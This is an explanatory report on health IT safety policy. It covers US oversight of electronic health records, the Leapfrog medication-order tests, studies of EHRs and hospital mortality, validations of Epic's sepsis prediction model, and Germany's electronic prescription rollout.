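The Institute of Medicine's report, released in November 2011, proposed requiring vendors to report deaths, serious injuries and unsafe conditions. Users would report voluntarily and in confidence, so that fear of punishment wouldn't lead them to hide problems. An independent federal body, modelled on the one that investigates plane crashes, would examine serious cases and publish its findings. The health secretary would also press vendors to drop contract clauses that stopped customers from sharing safety information.

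The committee recommended FDA regulation only if the health secretary judged that these steps had failed, but one member disagreed and wanted the FDA to regulate electronic health records immediately, as devices in its strictest class.

In April 2014 ONC, the FDA and the communications regulator proposed a milder measure, a Health IT Safety Center in which vendors, hospitals and officials would study problems and spread good practice. ONC asked for $5 million to start it in 2016, but Congress refused, according to Health Data Management's *Lack of Funds from Congress Leaves Health IT Safety Center in Limbo*. The Congressional Research Service doubted that ONC had the legal authority to run such a centre, even as a clearinghouse for information. ONC thought the researchers had overlooked part of its authority.

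ONC's *Health IT Safety Center Roadmap* (2015) set out a plan for the centre, which ONC now called a "collaboratory". Health Data Management's *Embattled Health IT Safety Center Gets New Name* reported that it would cost between $17.8 million and $20.6 million over five years. ONC's budget for 2016 stayed at $60.4 million, and the centre never opened. By 2018 the incentive programme for adopting electronic records had paid out more than $37 billion, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Ways to Improve Electronic Health Record Safety* (2018). The highest estimate for the centre was less than 0.06% of that amount.

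### The Cures Act and the rules up to 2026

In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which settled the FDA question largely in the vendors' favour. Software that stores or displays the equivalent of a paper chart is no longer a medical device, as long as it does not interpret the data to guide diagnosis or treatment. The exemption also requires the product to be part of a certified system, and eClinicalWorks had obtained its certificate with sixteen drug codes. The FDA can regulate an exempt product again if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to cause serious harm.

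The Act was much stricter about secrecy. To keep its certificate, a vendor must let customers discuss a product's usability and security and their experience of using it. ONC's 2020 rule put this into effect and barred vendors from enforcing older clauses that conflict with it. People who report an unsafe condition to a government agency, an accreditor or a patient safety organisation get the strongest protection. These requirements came after most hospitals had installed their systems.

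The Act also told ONC to collect and publish data on how certified records perform on topics such as usability and security, but it did not list safety among them. Pew urged ONC to build safety into the usability measures. AMIA (2017), the informatics association, joined Pew in warning Congress that proposed budget cuts would prevent ONC from fully setting up the programme. The measures ONC adopted in its January 2024 rule cover data access and exchange, and none of them counts injuries or faults.

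In 2016 ONC gave itself the power to review electronic health record products that posed serious risks to patients, and to suspend a product's certificate if the vendor did not fix the problem. A year later it weakened one part of the monitoring by no longer requiring random checks of products already on sale, so that certifiers could concentrate on complaints. Monitoring through complaints depends on customers recognising faults and feeling free to report them.

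In 2022, Medicare began asking hospitals to audit their record systems against a set of federal safety guides. Hospitals do not have to fix what they find, and the requirement does not apply to vendors, according to MDedge, a medical news site. Dean Sittig, a safety researcher in Texas, expected many hospitals to fix problems anyway once they saw the results.

ONC's stated priority in 2026 is moving data between systems, which it calls "data liquidity" in its latest budget request (ONC, 2026). The two central proposals of 2011, mandatory reporting by vendors and an independent investigator, have not become law.

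### Testing the systems with imaginary patients

Since reports can't show how safe the systems are, the next best thing is to test them where they are in use. The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit founded by large employers, has run such a test since 2009. It works like this:

1. A hospital enters a set of invented patients into its live record system, with their ages, diagnoses, allergies and laboratory results.
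2. A clinician orders drugs for them. Some of the orders are dangerous, and almost all of those come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died.
3. The clinician notes whether the system warns about each order or blocks it.
4. The score is the percentage of dangerous orders that the system catches. Harmless orders are mixed in, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals whose systems warn about too many of them.

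Classen, Holmgren and colleagues analysed the results of 2,314 hospitals from 2009 to 2018 in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (2020).

| Type of order | Caught in 2009 | Caught in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All dangerous orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and clashes between drugs | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks, such as age and laboratory results | 29.6% | 46.1% |
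| Best category: patient allergic to the drug | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Worst category: drug unsuitable for the patient's illness | 20.4% | 33.2% |

A third of the dangerous orders still passed without a warning after nearly a decade of federal spending. But scores rose while hospitals were rushing to meet deadlines, which counts somewhat against the idea that the rush made the average system more dangerous. Neither finding is strong evidence about the effect of the mandate itself, because the study has no group of hospitals without a mandate, and allergy warnings were already nearly perfect in 2009, before any payments.

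The group of hospitals taking the test also grew, from 157 in 2009 to 1,812 in 2018. The early volunteers probably cared more about safety than those who joined later, so the rise in scores may understate the improvement. It could also overstate it, because hospitals could learn the test by repeating it, and Classen and colleagues kept the better score when a hospital took it twice in a year. Memorising the answers would not have helped much, since Leapfrog gives each hospital a slightly different set of orders, whereas vendors had published scripts for certification.

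*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Medi-Span, a drug-checking product that hospitals plug into their records. Its results suggest that the weakness lies more in how hospitals use the product than in the product itself. With every warning switched on, as the maker ships it, Medi-Span scored 94 per cent. Hospitals using it in 2018 averaged 65.7 per cent, with individual scores from 24 to 100. The product caught every order for a drug unsuitable for the patient's age, while the hospitals caught 22 per cent.

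Two of the five researchers work for Medi-Span's maker, and the factory version is not a realistic target, because hospitals switch off warnings to keep doctors from seeing too many and ignoring them all. Still, the brand of record system explained only about 0.1 per cent of the variation in scores among these hospitals. The researchers point instead to how each hospital set the product up.

Certifiers never examined set-up, and hospitals had less time for it when the 2014 Edition software came late. A link between hurried set-up and low scores is therefore plausible, but neither group of researchers compared hospitals that rushed the set-up with hospitals that did not.

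### Deaths as the systems matured

Adler-Milstein and Jha, two of the researchers who measured adoption, also looked for an effect on deaths. *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality* (Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein, 2018) used Medicare claims from 3,249 hospitals for 2008 to 2013. It measured deaths within 30 days among patients aged 65 and over with any of 15 common conditions, according to UCSF's *Hospital Quality Improves Over Time with EHRs, Study Finds* (2018). The average risk-adjusted rate at the start was 13.46 deaths per 100 admissions.

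The researchers counted the basic functions in each hospital's record system and separated three associations:

- Each function that a hospital already had at the start went with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher.
- Each further year of using one of those functions went with a fall of 0.09 points.
- Each function added during the study went with a fall of 0.21 points a year.

The average hospital started with 5.7 functions and added 0.6 a year. The yearly fall in its death rate would then be

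(5.7 × 0.09) + (0.6 × 0.21) ≈ 0.64 points

which is close to the 0.67 fewer deaths per 100 admissions that the researchers themselves estimated for average adopters against non-adopters, according to Healthcare Innovation's *EHRs Tied with Lower Hospital Mortality, But Only After Systems Have Matured* (2018). Small and non-teaching hospitals gained most. For large and teaching hospitals the difference was not statistically significant.

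Hospitals had voluntarily bought the functions associated with higher mortality before the study began in 2008, when HITECH did not yet exist. The functions added later, many of them under the incentive programme, were associated with lower mortality. People often read these results as early harm followed by later gains, but if the figures measured cause and effect, they would reflect badly on early adopters and well on the mandate.

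These estimates probably do not measure cause and effect cleanly. Large and teaching hospitals were more likely to have electronic functions in 2008, and differences between hospitals that the risk adjustment missed could explain their higher death rates. The gains also look too big to credit to record software, since a yearly advantage of 0.67 points, sustained for five years, would remove a quarter of all the deaths. The researchers suggest that in small hospitals the new system prompted wider efforts to improve care.

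Other studies have mixed results. *The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals* (Lee, Kuo and Goodwin, 2013) compared the two years before adoption with the two years after at 708 hospitals between 2000 and 2007, when hospitals faced no deadline to adopt. Thirty-day mortality was 0.182 per cent lower after adoption. There was no sign of an early rise, though a two-year average could hide one in the first few months. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, a systematic review, covers studies in which more mature systems were generally associated with better outcomes, and one in which neither years of use nor the stage of Meaningful Use made a substantial difference.

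### What early harm would mean for a deadline

If the early harm is nevertheless real, a deadline brings forward both the harm and the gains. The net effect depends on how much worse a rushed start is than a careful one. Nobody has measured that difference, but the figures from Lin and colleagues can illustrate the trade-off.

This example uses hospitals that treat 10,000 such patients a year and add one function. A careful start raises the death rate by 0.11 percentage points, and the rate then falls by 0.09 points a year. We assume that a rushed start doubles the initial increase to 0.22 points, with the same improvement afterward. The table compares total deaths over five years with the total if the hospitals never added the function.

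| Choice | Deaths over five years |
|---|---|
| Careful start now | About 58 fewer |
| Rushed start now | About 3 fewer |
| Careful start after one year | About 28 fewer |
| Careful start after three years | About 4 more |

In this example, a one-year delay is much better than rushing if it allows a careful start, but a three-year delay is worse. The assumption that rushing doubles the initial harm is invented. If rushing raised that harm by only a tenth, even a one-year delay would lead to more deaths. The five-year limit also makes late starters look worse, because most of their gains would come after it.

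The improvement of 0.09 points a year isn't guaranteed either, since a hospital improves its system by finding faults and fixing them. If a contract stops it from learning about faults that other hospitals have found, the harm may last longer. Reporting is more valuable under a deadline because many hospitals are then in their first, worst year at the same time.

The size of the early harm seems to vary from place to place. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, a review of hospitals that switched systems, includes a study of Medicare patients that found no link between the switch and a standard set of safety events. At one large academic health system, however, safety reports about children's medication rose fivefold after the switch and returned to their old level within three months.

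### The missing baseline

That fivefold rise could mean five times as many errors, or it could mean that staff were watching the new system closely and reporting everything. The number of reports depends on several things at once:

reports = patients treated with the system × harms per patient × share of harms reported

Incident reports cannot show whether the deadlines made electronic records safer or more dangerous, because the United States had no reliable figure for the share of harms that staff reported, either before the deadlines or after them. Suppose a deadline raises the number of hospitals using electronic records from 1,000 to 4,000, all of similar size, and yearly reports rise from 100 to 400. If staff report the same share of harms as before, the risk to each patient is unchanged. If restrictive contracts have halved that share, the risk has doubled, and if training has doubled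 the share, the risk has halved. A fall in reports would be just as ambiguous.

Researchers can count errors directly, by the same method, before and after a system goes live. A team at Weill Cornell in New York did this when the institution replaced an older record system. Prescribing errors were highest before the switch and fell over the next two years, partly because staff kept refining the new system. The study covered only one institution, which was replacing existing software rather than adopting it for the first time. Doctors and hospitals had to report many figures to the government to earn their incentive payments, but these did not include error counts from before and after installation.

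## Sepsis alerts in US hospitals

Once a hospital keeps its records on a computer, software can check each new pulse, temperature and blood test as staff enter it, and warn them that a patient is getting worse. The best-known of these warnings in American hospitals is for sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals switched on the same sepsis alert, made by the records vendor Epic, before independent researchers had published a test of it. No government had ordered them to use it and they faced no deadline, but they did have to follow rules on treating sepsis faster.

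In sepsis, the body's overwhelming reaction to an infection damages tissue and can shut down organs. At least 1.7 million American adults develop it each year and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital, according to *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre in Minnesota. Every hospital has the basic treatment, antibiotics and intravenous fluids, but sepsis is hard to notice in time because many other illnesses also cause fever and a fast heartbeat.

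Estimates of the harm from delayed treatment vary. CIDRAP reports that survival falls by up to 8 per cent for each hour without treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 4 per cent rise in mortality per hour. Using the lower figure, if 20 of every 100 patients would die with prompt treatment, an hour's delay would add slightly less than one death. Treating everyone who might have sepsis would also cause harm, because unnecessary antibiotics have side effects and help resistant bacteria spread.

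### Rules about care, and software that no rule required

In 2012 Rory Staunton, a twelve-year-old from New York, died of sepsis after a hospital sent him home. In 2013 the state ordered its hospitals to adopt written protocols for recognising and treating sepsis, and to report how well staff followed them and what happened to the patients.

Medicare followed in October 2015 with SEP-1, a national quality measure for hospitals. Within three hours, staff must measure the patient's lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen), take blood cultures and give broad-spectrum antibiotics. The sickest patients also need a set volume of fluid and further steps within six hours. If staff miss one step, the hospital gets no credit for that patient. At first Medicare penalised only hospitals that failed to report their results, but from the 2026 fiscal year the score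 itself affects what a hospital is paid.

These rules require hospitals to adopt a way of treating patients, and neither New York nor Medicare required any particular alert. A hospital could comply with a paper checklist and an attentive nurse, so the rules are only indirectly linked to the software. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* lists federal quality measures as an additional motive for finding sepsis early. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) attributes the spread of automated tools to a clinical guideline that strongly recommends screening hospital patients for sepsis but has no legal force.

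The dates also suggest that SEP-1 alone did not lead to the software. Epic began developing predictive models in 2014 and built the sepsis model on records from 2013 to 2015, so work started before SEP-1 took effect. Hospitals already had electronic record systems, many of them bought with federal subsidies, and 56 per cent of hospitals and health systems used Epic's, which helped the alert spread. Healthcare Innovation reported that the Michigan researchers who tested the alert blamed its spread on easy integration with those systems and on loose federal regulation. Comparing uptake in New York with uptake in other states might show how much the rules contributed, but none of these researchers did so.

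At most, the evidence shows that the rules made hospitals want an early warning of sepsis, and that Epic had one ready. No rule set a date for adopting the software, so a deadline can't explain why so many hospitals used it untested. The case is still useful here because it shows how much testing vendors and hospitals did without a deadline.

### The Michigan test

The Epic Sepsis Model scores every patient from 0 to 100 by adding up weighted items from the patient's record, and it recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems. Each hospital chooses the score at which the software raises an alert, and Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

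Epic told customers that the model had an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen hospital stay in which the patient developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen stay in which the patient did not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, a test on patients whose data the developer had not used, in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Singh chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning at the university's hospital, which already had the alert. The researchers analyzed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis by criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control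 and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores from after sepsis began. The model's AUC was 0.63.

The hospital's threshold was 6. The totals that the researchers published are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 per cent, and missed the other 1,709. It raised alerts on 6,971 stays, of which 12 per cent involved sepsis. If the hospital had picked 6,971 stays at random, it would have caught about 460 cases, so the model was better than chance, but not by enough to rely on.

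These figures assume that staff check each patient once. If staff rechecked patients every time the score passed 6, to catch sepsis developing in the next four hours, they would need 109 checks to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation.

An alert is most useful for patients whom clinicians would otherwise treat late. The model flagged 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics. It missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, and about 680 of them (40 per cent) did not receive timely antibiotics either. The model therefore flagged about a fifth of the roughly 870 patients who were treated late. It generated alerts in 38 hospital stays for each late-treated patient it flagged.

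### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the study, telling Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants alerts on many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before going live. It also said that in real use the model would probably have found the 183 patients whom staff might have missed.

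The complaint about the threshold is weak. The hospital's own operations committee had chosen 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, and a higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms but more missed cases. The AUC would have stayed the same, since it summarises performance at every threshold. The point about tuning is fairer, but it implies that a hospital could not predict its own results from the AUC on Epic's information sheet.

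The disagreement over how to define sepsis matters more. Epic counted a stay as sepsis if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and it dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A model can score well on such a test by flagging patients whose doctors have already started treatment.

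Epic also told Pew Charitable Trusts, for *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, that the Michigan researchers had overlooked two published studies of the model, and it cited hospitals where fewer patients died after the alert went live. The company reported a 22 per cent reduction in sepsis deaths at Prisma Health in South Carolina in one statement and a 4 per cent reduction in another, which may be the relative and absolute figures for the same change. Before-and-after figures like these can mislead, because staff who are looking harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which are less likely to be fatal.

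### Predictions that came too late

A second Michigan team measured how much of the model's accuracy came from doctors' own decisions. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) used 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. The team calculated the AUC three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

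| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A "sign of treatment" was an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85 per cent of the hospital stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. Without such clues, the model's predictions were slightly worse than chance.

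This standard is strict, because cutting off the record early leaves the model with less data of every kind, and a lactate test may be part of a routine set of orders rather than a sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. When the researchers cut the record off only at the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUC was 0.55, which is still poor for software meant to warn people who have not yet noticed sepsis.

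Kamran and colleagues also point out that SEP-1 rewards hospitals for treating sepsis early. When the measure works as intended, doctors act sooner, which leaves less time for an alert to provide new information. SEP-1 therefore probably made the software less useful while also making hospitals want it.

### Other hospitals, other results

Both Michigan studies came from one large academic hospital, which takes unusually sick patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later test of the model on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients.

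*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies of the original model, covering 922,754 cases, and reports a pooled AUC of 0.65. Almost all of the variation between the results reflected real differences between hospitals rather than chance, though this is nearly inevitable with samples this large. When Wong and colleagues later tested the original model at four health systems, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Some hospitals could therefore achieve performance in Epic's advertised range, but a hospital had to run its own test to find out whether it was one of them.

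A single test of a sepsis alert would not be enough, because the alert's behavior can change later. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, sepsis alerts jumped at 24 hospitals even though the hospitals had fewer patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

### The revised model

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses a different statistical method and which hospitals can train on their own past patients. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, describes this as a retreat from the earlier promise of a model that worked without local adjustment. By August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

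Three groups published validations of the new version in 2026. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits in four health systems just after each switched to it, while the old version ran unseen in the background. The new version performed better at every site. At a threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of its alerts were correct, compared with 7 to 14 per cent of the old version's.

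Dutta and colleagues tested the software at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the Boston area, before deciding whether to use it. For almost six months in 2024 it scored every adult patient, but staff saw none of the scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar silent test at Tufts Medicine, also near Boston, which used Epic's standard version without training it on local data.

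| Test | Hospital stays and emergency visits | Trained on local patients | AUC per stay | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (set in advance) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

An AUC of around 0.9 can go with alerts that are mostly wrong because sepsis is rare among all the people who come through a hospital. The share of alerts that are right is

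(s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where *p* is the share of patients who develop sepsis, *s* the share of those whom the model catches, and *f* the share of other patients for whom it raises a false alarm. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, which had the highest AUC, the figures were about 1.8, 60 and 4 per cent. The formula gives 22 per cent, close to the 20 per cent measured. If 7 per cent of patients had sepsis and the model were just as accurate, more than half of its alerts would be right. But wards with that much sepsis hold sicker patients, and the model finds those harder to tell apart.

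Dutta and colleagues' results show how the patient mix affects the AUC. Two thirds of their cases were people whom the emergency department treated and sent home, and a model can easily score someone with a sprained ankle below someone with a failing kidney. The AUC fell from 0.89 for all cases to 0.75 for admitted patients.

The model's measured performance also depends on how researchers count the alerts. The usual method takes each patient's highest score and checks whether it passed the threshold. Tuttle and colleagues argue that this makes the model look better than it is, because patients without sepsis tend to leave within hours, which gives it few chances to be wrong. When they instead checked each hour's score against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. Many hospitals also silence an alert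 for some hours after staff dismiss it. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC was 0.53, since an early false alert could block a later true one. Hour-by-hour results at other sites suggest that hospitals that train the model locally would probably do better.

Epic seems to have repaired the worst flaw of the original model. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues also found little change, except that for one definition of sepsis the AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores up to the first lactate test.

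It is less certain that the warning arrives early enough. The new version's median warning came 2 to 10 hours before patients met the formal definition of sepsis, depending on the health system. But in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians who were shown eight real cases would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before that same point. Deciding early is easier in a survey than on a crowded ward at night. Nobody has yet shown that fewer patients die where the new version is in use. For the original, Dutta and colleagues found one study that suggested a benefit, and they thought it had a high potential for bias.

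The two silent tests in Boston were careful evaluations done before deployment, and neither needed a new law. In the larger study, staff at the four hospital systems already depended on Epic's alerts, so the researchers could not silence both versions to compare them fairly. Once a hospital relies on a tool, it is harder to test a replacement fairly.

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025) found from a national survey that 65 per cent of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44 per cent had checked it for bias. Because hospitals were reporting on themselves, the true shares are more likely to be lower than higher.

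### Payments for switching it on

Hospitals also had a financial incentive to adopt the alert. In 2017 Epic started its Honor Roll, which pays customers that adopt its recommended features. In July 2021 the health news outlet STAT reported that health systems had received up to $1 million for adopting predictive algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Employees at several large systems told STAT that the sepsis alert routinely failed to spot cases in advance. Some hospitals reported benefits, but only after refining the model for at least a year.

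Epic replied that it did not charge for the sepsis model, that the Honor Roll was voluntary, and that joining required a sepsis prediction model but not Epic's. A hospital could use another vendor's model or build its own, so the incentive was not limited to Epic's product. But for a hospital that had no model, the free one already in its records system was by far the easiest way to qualify.

The Honor Roll works much like an adoption mandate set by a company, and as far as is known, it paid hospitals for having a model, not for showing that the model worked. Glenn Cohen, who directs Harvard's centre for health law policy, said that outsiders could not check this because Epic had published neither the criteria nor the method for calculating the payments. It is also not known how many hospitals the money influenced, because the sepsis requirement was one item in a long list of upgrades.

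The payments continued in 2026, when FMOL Health in Louisiana received $755,000 and Temple Health in Philadelphia $418,000, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic’s 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* (2026). That year's programme categories range from patient experience to "staying current", and the article does not mention a sepsis requirement. A separate ranking with no payments, Gold Stars, scores customers on how many Epic features they have set up and how much staff use them. Judy Faulkner, Epic's founder, told customers that those with more stars do better financially, but said the company could not call the relationship causal.

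### Did the rules on care save lives?

New York's rules seem to have helped. Kahn and colleagues, in *JAMA*, in 2019, compared the state with Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey, which had no such rules, using about a million sepsis admissions to 509 hospitals between 2011 and September 2015. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 26.3 to 22.0 per cent in New York and from 22.0 to 19.1 per cent in the other states. The extra fall in New York was therefore

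(26.3 − 22.0) − (22.0 − 19.1) = 1.4 percentage points

The researchers also adjusted for differences between patients and for earlier trends. They estimated that by the tenth quarter after the rules began, New York's death rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than the other states' experience predicted, with a margin of error from 1.0 to 5.4. New York had about 18,700 sepsis admissions a quarter, so this would mean about 600 fewer deaths in that quarter.

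New York's results call for caution because the state started with a much higher death rate, and places with bad figures often improve faster whatever anyone does. Staff under orders to look for sepsis may also have found more mild cases, as may have happened at Prisma Health. Still, the comparison group makes this better evidence than anything available for the alert itself. The period studied ended about two years before Epic's model reached hospitals, so any gains there came without that software.

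The results for SEP-1 are weaker. Rhee and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*, 2021) studied 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 hospitals. The share who had a lactate test rose from 55 per cent in late 2013 to 77 per cent in late 2017, with a jump when the measure began. The share who died or went to hospice care was 20.3 per cent before SEP-1 and 20.4 per cent after it. Barbash and colleagues (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2021) found much the same at 11 hospitals. Two years after SEP-1 began, lactate testing within three hours was 24 percentage points higher than expected and prompt antibiotics were up by about 5 points, but deaths had not changed measurably.

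Townsend and colleagues reported in *CHEST* in 2022 that 22 per cent of Medicare patients who received every step of the measure died within 30 days, against 27 per cent of similar patients who did not. Some of that gap may arise because patients with obvious sepsis are easier to treat as the measure requires, a difference that matching on recorded characteristics can't fully remove.

The largest increases were in the steps that were easiest to order and document, such as lactate tests, which are quick to request but don't treat sepsis. Prompt antibiotic treatment, which matters more, rose only a little, and many patients were already getting it before the measure existed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of measurable and unmeasurable work would predict this pattern. A proposed national measure would judge hospitals by deaths from sepsis, using the CDC's definition. That would be closer to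 what patients care about, but it would also give hospitals a reason to record more mild cases.

### Sepsis alerts as medical devices in 2026

The Cures Act of 2016 exempted most record-keeping software from FDA regulation. It also exempted some software that advises clinicians, as long as they can check the reasons for its advice themselves. In guidance from September 2022, the FDA listed software that raises an alarm for sepsis as an example of what it still considers a device. Epic's alert had been in use for about five years by then. Pew Charitable Trusts had noted in 2021 that the tool did not have to pass FDA review, and that nobody had to report centrally if faulty AI led to poor care.

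The FDA has since set up a premarket review for such products, though much of the market is outside it. In 2024 it cleared the first AI sepsis tool, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, and created a device category for software that helps to predict or diagnose sepsis. The ImmunoScore gives a single reading for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis enough to order a blood culture. On 30 April 2026 the agency cleared a second product in the category, made by Bayesian Health, that monitors every adult patient continuously and flags high risk.

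The clearance puts Bayesian's product in class II, the middle of three risk classes. In its letter, the FDA (2026) says the company must maintain a quality system that covers design changes, label the product truthfully, and tell the agency about harm linked to the device. The summary filed with the application also lists settings and patient groups in which nobody has validated the product, including maternity units and patients who have just had surgery. Hospitals that installed Epic's original alert had no comparable public document.

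The standard for regulatory clearance is not very high. Bayesian had to show that its product was "substantially equivalent" to the ImmunoScore, although the ImmunoScore gives a single score to patients suspected of having sepsis and Bayesian's product monitors the whole hospital. The best evidence for Bayesian's product is a 2022 study of more than 764,000 encounters at five hospitals, in which patients were 18 per cent less likely to die when clinicians acted on the alerts, according to CIDRAP. Clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so part of that difference may come from which patients they chose.

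Company officials call Bayesian's product the first cleared AI device that detects sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The small company had to go through FDA review and must report failures. If the officials are right, Epic's revised model, the country's most widely used sepsis alert, is in use at 731 hospitals without clearance or the same duty to report. The FDA loosened its general policy on decision-support software in January 2026, but it kept the sepsis category and used it again in April.

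Under a January 2024 rule from ONC, the office that certifies electronic records, vendors of certified records must tell customers how they developed and tested the predictive models they supply, including any external validation. In December 2025 ONC proposed dropping that requirement as part of a wider cut in regulation.

In the meantime, Medicare may start to pay for alerts directly. In May 2026, Bayesian was waiting to hear whether hospitals that use its system would receive extra payments starting in October, according to Medical Device Network. Such payments go only to technologies that the FDA has authorised, so a hospital could not collect them for an alert that the FDA had not reviewed.

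## Germany's electronic prescriptions and patient records

German law set national start dates for electronic prescriptions and for an electronic patient record for everyone with statutory health insurance. The health ministry called off the prescription launch after a weak trial. It also delayed nationwide use of the patient record after security researchers broke into it, though critics think the delay was too short.

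The federal government owns a majority of Gematik, the company responsible for both systems. Its other shareholders include the German Medical Association and the umbrella organisation of the statutory health insurers, so some of those who vote on a rollout would have to deal with the problems if it went badly.

### Prescriptions: a count instead of a date

From 1 January 2022, the law required electronic prescriptions to work nationwide. A doctor's software had to issue the prescription, the network had to transmit it, a pharmacy had to accept it, and the patient's insurer had to pay the bill.

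Gematik began testing in Berlin and Brandenburg in July 2021, initially planning for about 50 practices and 120 pharmacies. A paper from the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament, cites press reports that no real prescription had completed all four steps by the autumn. On 29 September, Gematik's shareholders extended the regional test by two months but kept the January date, according to Das E-Rezept für Deutschland's *Test phase for the e-prescription is extended* (2021). They also dropped a voluntary nationwide start planned for October. German practices used about 130 software systems, many of which still lacked a certified update, and too few insurers were taking part, according to *E-Rezept*, a report for pharmacy staff by PTA IN LOVE.

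Up to this point the programme had followed the familiar pattern of keeping the launch date when software is late and cutting the time for testing. But Gematik had set a minimum of 1,000 test prescriptions. By the end of November doctors had issued far fewer, and the shareholders warned against the January start, according to Basic Tutorials, a technology site. On 20 December the newly appointed health ministry told Gematik in a letter that the launch could not go ahead because the conditions for a safe nationwide introduction did not exist. PTA IN LOVE's *Kein E-Rezept ab 1. Januar* quotes the letter.

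Gematik's chief executive, Markus Leyck Dieken, had insisted that autumn that the system worked and that Gematik had delivered its part on time, according to the medical news site DocCheck. He may have been right about Gematik's part, but patients could use electronic prescriptions only at pharmacies able to read them.

The ministry named no new date. The shareholders agreed on quality criteria, including at least 30,000 prescriptions successfully billed to insurers, as PTA IN LOVE's *E-Rezept* reported. Counting billed prescriptions is stricter than counting those redeemed at a pharmacy, because it includes billing, the last step, where the Berlin trial had reportedly failed. The larger number also makes rare faults easier to find. A fault that affects one prescription in 10,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing among 1,000 prescriptions and a 95 per cent chance among 30,000.

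The total of 30,000 prescriptions does not measure how widely testing was spread across practices and software systems, though, and narrow testing had been the main problem. It would be about 230 prescriptions for each of 130 software systems if they were shared evenly, but a few keen practices with good software could have supplied most of them.

The insurers also promised to work with pharmacies so that technical billing faults would not lead to refused payments. Without that promise, pharmacies would have had good reason to stay out of the trial, because they risked having to pay for the drugs themselves.

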